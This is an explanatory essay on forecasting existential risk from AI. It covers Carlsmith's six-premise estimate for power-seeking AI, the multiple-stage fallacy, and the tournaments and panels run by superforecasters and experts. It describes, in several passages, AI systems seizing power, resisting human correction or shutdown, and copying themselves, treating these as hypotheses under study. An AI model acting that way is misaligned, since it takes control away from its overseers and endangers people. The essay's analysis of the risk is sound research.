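Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company that trains its models with little compute may use far more on the experiments it needs to learn how. The old *AI 2027* model left those experiments out, and including them made its forecast a year later.

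## Breaking the risk of catastrophe into steps

Knowing when advanced AI will arrive doesn't tell you how dangerous it will be. To estimate the danger, forecasters often list the things that would all have to happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability is the chance of an event given that the earlier events have already happened. If the forecaster estimates the probabilities this way, the formula is exact even when the events influence each other, but forgetting the condition can make the answer badly wrong.

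### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He examined the worry that an AI system with slightly wrong objectives might try to gain power over people and keep it, because money, computers and influence help with almost any objective. Unlike a leaking nuclear reactor, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist, a capable AI system might try to stop people from fixing the problem.

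The systems he had in mind are better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His premises are about what happens by 2070, and each one assumes that the ones before it are true:

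1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65 per cent).
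5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent

He gave the alignment premise only 40 per cent partly because he thought that training systems hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that testers would catch many bad systems before anyone deployed them. He also gave 40 per cent to the step from $1 trillion of damage to the disempowerment of humanity. Damage of $1 trillion is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity losing control of the world, and a disaster of that size might provoke new laws, product recalls or bans. But he thought a world where things had already gone that wrong would be in serious trouble.

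In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his estimate above 10 per cent. He didn't change the six original figures, so readers can't tell which step he had become more worried about.

### Small disagreements add up

Suppose one reader is slightly more worried than Carlsmith and adds 10 percentage points to his probability for each premise, capping the last at 100%. Another is slightly less worried and subtracts 10 points from each.

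- 10 points more: 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 12.7 per cent
- 10 points fewer: 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 1.6 per cent

Neither reader is more than 10 points away from Carlsmith on any question, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith's own low and high values also gave a wide range, from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

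Raising a premise's probability by ten points increases the total most when that probability is low. Raising the alignment premise from 40 to 50 per cent increases the total by a quarter, while raising the incentives premise from 80 to 90 increases it by only an eighth. Even certainty that APS systems would exist by 2070 would raise Carlsmith's estimate only from 5 per cent to 8, if nothing else changed. An early arrival could raise it further, since it would leave less time to solve the safety problem and so raise the later probabilities too.

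### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the paper and give their own estimates. Twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, with a median just under 3 per cent. The lowest was from the philosopher David Thorstad and the highest from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who explained his estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and several of them already worked on AI risk, so the median isn't an expert consensus.

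Some reviewers reached the same total from very different estimates for the individual steps. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2 per cent. Wallace thought there was a 10 per cent chance of APS systems by 2070, and a 95 per cent chance that deployed systems would do enormous damage if the earlier steps happened. The engineer put the chance of APS systems at 90 per cent and the chance of enormous damage at 10 per cent.

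The other assessment came from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding, with a $231,000 contract for the forecasting company Good Judgment. As Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecasters first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform and revised their answers. The published figures are the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023.

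| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares | Thorstad's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% | 20% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 30% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 69% | 0.00002% |
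| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | over 77% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. They thought that people would probably build powerful systems and have trouble aligning them, but that the world would cope. On separate questions they gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6 per cent chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

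Carlsmith moved only a little towards their numbers. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and their record is much better established for short-range questions than for ones decades away. He also thought their 40 per cent for the last premise was more an ethical judgement than a forecast, since it depends on whether a future run by AI systems could still be good. But he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him somewhat less worried. He also knew from a larger forecasting tournament that superforecasters tend to be less worried about AI than he is.

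### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main objection to these chains is that they involve what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people don't update enough on the earlier steps when they judge the later ones, and that they leave out other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky also says people avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely.

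Soares gives a simple version of the last point. If you want to seem reasonably uncertain, you will give each step a probability of around one half, and n steps will give you about 1 in 2ⁿ:

- 6 steps: 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent
- 3 steps: 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent

Carlsmith's 5 per cent is between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the number of steps.

The usual example of the fallacy is about politics. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At a 50 per cent chance for each, he had about a 2 per cent chance of winning, and he won. Suppose there was an even chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate who would pass any stage 90 per cent of the time, and that otherwise he would pass any stage 10 per cent of the time. From the outside, every stage looks like a coin flip.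 But his real chance of passing all six is:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27 per cent

Passing the first stage is strong evidence that he is the strong candidate, so his chance of passing the second should rise from 50 to 82 per cent. Leaving it at 50 is a mistake because the formula uses his chance of passing the second stage given that he passed the first.

With AI, the equivalent of a strong candidate would be a fact that makes several steps more likely at once. Carlsmith suggested a very fast takeoff, a generally incompetent civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He also pointed out that some steps have little to do with each other. The difficulty of alignment, for example, doesn't depend much on how well governments react to accidents.

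Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. In an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he tried to keep his numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. He also argued, in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that refusing to break a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. When an outcome does require many things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then being hit by lightning, it is right to multiply the probabilities.

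Soares was not satisfied by a shorter chain, because survival can also be split into steps. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research field that takes the problem seriously. If the probabilities of these are 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research field solved an easy problem. That is a fair reply, and it applies equally to chains for catastrophe. Splitting either outcome into enough steps can make it look unlikely. Harms imagines a forecaster who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over the century.

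Long chains of steps seem to push estimates down, judging by the reviewers' numbers. The superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times what their six answers imply. Kokotajlo, another of the twelve reviewers, gave an overall estimate of 65 per cent, but his six answers multiply to about 44 per cent. Soares got 77 per cent from three steps and 69 per cent from six. The superforecasters' gap could partly be an artefact, since multiplying the medians for each step doesn't necessarily give the median of everyone's totals. Kokotajlo and Soares were already worried about the fallacy, so they may have been looking for it.

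A chain of premises also doesn't count catastrophes that happen some other way. For instance, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity with no financial incentive. Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound for this reason and added a percentage point or two. He deliberately left out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems to seize power. Lifland, who gave a 30 per cent chance that all six premises were true, raised his figure to between 35 and 40 per cent for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

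### A newer chain

The same argument started again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. One reviewer, a philosophy blogger, thought that humanity had five ways to avoid disaster, and estimated the chance that each would work if the ones before it had failed:

- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents: 10 per cent
- ordinary training makes them safe enough: 70 per cent
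- better alignment methods work: 70 per cent
- a frightening near miss makes people shut the systems down: 60 per cent
- the AI turns out not to be able to defeat humanity: 20 per cent

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 per cent.

The reviewer knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier ones had failed. Harms argued that saying so isn't enough, and that the reviewer had made all three of Yudkowsky's mistakes. For example, the reviewer gave both ordinary training and the better methods a 70 per cent chance of success. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, so the better methods are less likely to work too. Lowering their chance from 70 to 40 per cent doubles the total risk to 5.2 per cent.

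The chain also covers only part of the danger. The reviewer put the risk from people misusing AI at about 8 per cent, three times his figure for misaligned AI. Harms would add cases where most AI systems are safe but one goes rogue, or where people gradually hand over power to AI to keep up with their competitors.

### Vague premises

Another complaint is that the premises are vague. The questionnaire for reviewers, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described some of the claims as "imprecisely operationalized". It is unclear, for example, what counts as a "strong" incentive or as "much harder". Three of the twelve reviewers asked for clearer definitions of planning or strategic awareness. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could be read in two ways. If people are answering different questions, the table above overstates their disagreement in some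 places and understates it in others.

The premise about damage is much clearer, since economists could at least estimate afterwards whether the damage had reached $1 trillion. The alignment premise has no comparable measure. In reviewing the evidence, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) replaced Carlsmith's premises with related claims. One was that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can test.

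Carlsmith mostly accepted the complaint. He wrote that his premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market, but that rough numbers are more informative than phrases like "significant risk". One person can at least keep the same interpretation across all six premises. He also warned that very precise premises can leave out scenarios that matter, because real disasters rarely fit a definition exactly.

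A better answer is to find events that people can check. In interviews for *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds about AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with definite rules for settling them. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million disabling an AI system that has been doing things like hacking or taking control of financial accounts. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast.

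Among the questions that will have answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, scored only about 6 per cent of the maximum for informativeness. The scores are also rough, because there were only eight forecasters. No single event is likely to settle the argument, but the method gives people who disagree a list of events to watch.

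### Would AI systems want that much power?

Thorstad's review gave the alignment premise a probability of 0.1 per cent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues more fully against that premise and the one about harmful power-seeking. He says both rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He accepts that idea, but Carlsmith's argument also requires AI systems to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

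Slight misalignment isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that cared a bit too much about people drinking green tea would technically be misaligned, but it wouldn't be a cause for worry. The known examples of training gone wrong are also small, and many involve very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad expects more capable systems to understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it answered that it wouldn't.

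The distinction between finding power useful and wanting it whatever the consequences is a good one, and Carlsmith doesn't make it clearly enough in his six premises. The GPT-4o test is much weaker evidence. A model's answer to a hypothetical question isn't a good guide to what it would do on a long task with real resources, and understanding human values isn't the same as caring about them. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess, which wouldn't start trying to win however intelligent it became, even though it would know that most players want to. A weak argument for a claim is a reason to be unsure about it, but it doesn't justify odds of a thousand to one against.

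### Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, estimated the risk from AI as a whole instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. He put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10, the largest part of his 1 in 6 estimate for all existential risks. He started from his overall impression and adjusted it for the evidence, because he rejected the common habit of starting near zero and waiting for proof. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent for AI.

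An overall judgement avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, but it is hard to argue with because a critic can't see which step went wrong. Ord's estimate can be partly broken down. He took experts to believe there was about an even chance that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within the century, so his 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if that happens. In Carlsmith's original chain, the equivalent figure once APS systems are possible is 8 per cent. Ord therefore seems to have been more pessimistic about what happens after powerful AI arrives, though the comparison is loose because their dates and definitions differ.

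Ord returned to the subject in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said some dangers had become smaller and others larger because of the move from game-playing agents to language models that learn from human writing, and the race between companies to build them. He did not replace his estimate of 1 in 10, and other writers were still quoting him at about 10 per cent in 2025.

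## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Carlsmith's six probabilities were one person's judgments, and Open Philanthropy picked his reviewers. A less personal method is to recruit a large group, ask everyone the same carefully worded questions and reward the most accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has done most of this work on AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, co-founded it.

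### Scoring and combining forecasts

A forecasting question needs a clear rule for settling the answer. For example, "Will an AI reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" is easier to settle than "Will AI be good at mathematics soon?" When the answer is a date, forecasters usually give several years, such as those by which they think the event has a 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance of having happened.

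The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, their expected score is:

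q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on what the forecaster believes, so they do best by stating p = q. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, also rewards honesty but penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

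Telling good forecasters from mediocre ones takes a lot of questions. Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 70 per cent, and one forecaster says 70 while another says 60. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 a question on average, while luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09. The first forecaster would need around 230 independent questions to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead.

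Researchers usually combine a group's answers by taking the median. If five people put the chance of extinction at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 3 and 22 per cent, the median is 0.4 per cent and the mean is 5.2 per cent, about thirteen times as high. The median stops one very worried person from dominating the result, but it also doesn't show that anyone gave such a high estimate.

None of this scoring works for a question about 2100, because the answer will come too late for today's forecasters to learn from it, and after extinction nobody would be left to score. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. The hope behind this *reciprocal scoring* is that forecasters who don't know what other careful people will say will do best by predicting whatever they conclude is true after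 careful thought. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on some questions with known answers, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it rewards agreement even when the whole group is wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They forecast alone, then worked in teams and revised their answers over four stages. They also explained their reasoning, and the organisers paid prizes for good explanations. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and the table adds the medians for AI alone. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10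 per cent of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent from nuclear weapons and 2.1 per cent from AI, but they thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked them to assume that transformative AI or AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, more than four times their estimate without that assumption.

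Despite the gap, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

Months of argument and cash incentives changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found this hard to reconcile with both sides carefully weighing evidence. They thought it fitted better with people looking for support for what they already believed, on questions so distant that they would never be embarrassed by being wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

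Participants have offered more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and should have concentrated on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. He said many superforecasters took recent progress for the usual hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others complained of hasty answers and slow replies. About 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

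The experts who remained were not a random sample of their fields. Tetlock's team had invited effective altruists to sign up through a notice on the EA Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The briefing material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5 per cent, which gave anyone unsure what to write a number to copy.

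The most worrying result came from the Institute's separate survey of the public, which asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when the survey asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. That is a 750,000-fold difference. One of the Institute's staff expected the wording to matter much less to superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities, and to experts, who mostly had settled views. Both expectations are reasonable, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change the superforecasters' figure by a factor of 750.

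### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Nearly everyone had expected too little progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

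| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecaster who said 2.3 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one who said 8.6 per cent gets 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. It is fairer to count the four results as one large surprise, since language models improving faster than expected explains them all. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four gives about 3 in 100,000, but that assumes the results were independent.

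By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat members of the public.

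Neither group, however, was more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all 169 people's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even after months of discussion, the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

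The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-term risks. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are a reason to doubt their timelines, but a weaker reason to dismiss their view of the danger. Even when told to assume that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, they gave a probability of extinction that was a third of the experts'.

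More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

After the tournament the Institute tried a smaller, more intensive format. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, in April and May 2023, to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

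The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not due to misunderstanding.

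The researchers then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would have answers by 2030 and would move people's estimates of the risk by 2100. They illustrate a good one with a worried participant who starts at 25 per cent and gives some reassuring event a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7:

0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 ≈ 25

A participant whose forecast is 25 per cent should expect their forecast after learning the answer to a crux to average 25 per cent, or they should already have changed their mind. A crux can therefore produce a big update only some of the time. One of the best cruxes the researchers found was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about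 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Both sides thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worriers gave 88 per cent. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median worrier expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and doubted arguments with many steps. Worriers reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

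The gap nearly closed when the groups forecast the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Some of the original gap came from a narrow definition of existential catastrophe. A collapse counted only if world output stayed below $1 trillion, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This excluded a future in which AI ruled for ever over a billion reasonably prosperous people, which would usually count as an existential catastrophe.

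Several sceptics said their own probabilities were alarming. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, since both were "too damn high".

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Both projects recorded opinions from before the current wave of AI or soon after it began. Since June 2025 the Institute has run a panel that answers new questions every month and will continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The four groups of experts gave much the same answers, which is surprising because economists have a reputation as sceptics and AI company staff as enthusiasts.

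Like the tournament's forecasters, the panel has underestimated AI progress. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That score is rough because it represents five problems out of 15, but AI reached within weeks a level that the median expert had expected to take five years.

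The panel's timelines are still far longer than those of Kokotajlo and Lifland. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

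People will probably quote 2050 as the date when experts expect AGI, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century and leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't. Including that chance, the probability of AGI reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. That happens roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, around 2057.

Experts and superforecasters on the panel who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters by more. They may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, experts forecast that the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and 18 days later METR measured 3.1 hours.

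The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives these probabilities that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

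The experts attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. They think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. In 2022, by contrast, superforecasters had been less worried than experts.

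Such figures depend heavily on definitions. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 out of 24 areas of AI risk. They would hardly have answered that way if they had in mind the death of a tenth of humanity. A politician who hears only that experts expect a catastrophe cannot tell which kind they mean.

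### The question that went wrong

Getting a single estimate from the catastrophe table requires a probability for rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25 per cent chance and slow progress 75 per cent, ignoring scenarios in between, gets a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100. The panel's first survey seemed to provide the probability of rapid progress. The Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

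The experts were actually asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out on the EA Forum that the answer to this question is a share of votes, not a probability. The Institute's staff at first defended their wording, but a fuller argument from titotal, the physicist who had criticised the *AI 2027* model in detail, persuaded them.

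Suppose you think rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, you expect 90 per cent of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, you expect 10 per cent of them to say so anyway. The average vote share is:

0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 10 = 26 per cent

The Institute scored by squared error, so your best answer is 26, not 20. Under absolute error, it would be 10. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and there is no way to tell how many others did.

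The Institute corrected its report. Its staff said they needed a question they could score in 2030, and that a panel's votes can be counted while "rapid progress" can't. They also noted, correctly, that their main findings didn't depend on this question, but it was the closest the survey came to asking whether AI would soon transform the world. Bouchard's original complaint was that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including robots that unload dishwashers in some homes. One of the survey's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

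### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology together. They object to these probabilities even with careful wording. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but argue that nobody has a good basis for these particular ones and that a government needs a basis before it restricts people's freedom. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways.

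A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting outcomes in a *reference class*, a set of past events that resemble the one in question. Car insurers do this with the accidents of similar drivers. Even an event that has never happened, such as a country leaving the eurozone, can have a reference class, in this case other broken agreements. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

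A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one that size hits and how much dust it throws up. Forecasters have no equivalent theory for AI. Estimates that start from the computing power of the brain rely on much less certain assumptions, and they don't address loss of control.

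The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgement, supported by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can help with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent and so overstates every smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. It would take about a hundred million questions to reliably tell the two apart with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. The logarithmic score also penalises underestimates so severely that an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high.

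The calculation depends on that mix, though. If both forecasters were asked about 500 one-in-a-million events, the exaggerator, who gives each a 1 per cent chance, would expect five to happen. If 1 per cent were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so 500 questions would be enough to catch the exaggeration. Researchers can therefore test whether people overestimate small risks in general, but not whether they overestimate this one, so the argument still depends on the choice of reference class.

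Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the spread of answers. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1 per cent or less. The reasons participants wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting, so averaging their answers may only average their shared bias.

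They do accept forecasts of outcomes that people can check, such as benchmark scores or effects on jobs, and Narayanan co-wrote the panel's first report. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

### Answering the objection

A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone, as they also say, that restrictions would probably make things worse. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a principle about government, not about forecasting. Someone who thinks the burden belongs on companies building a possibly dangerous technology can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about probabilities and come to the opposite conclusion.

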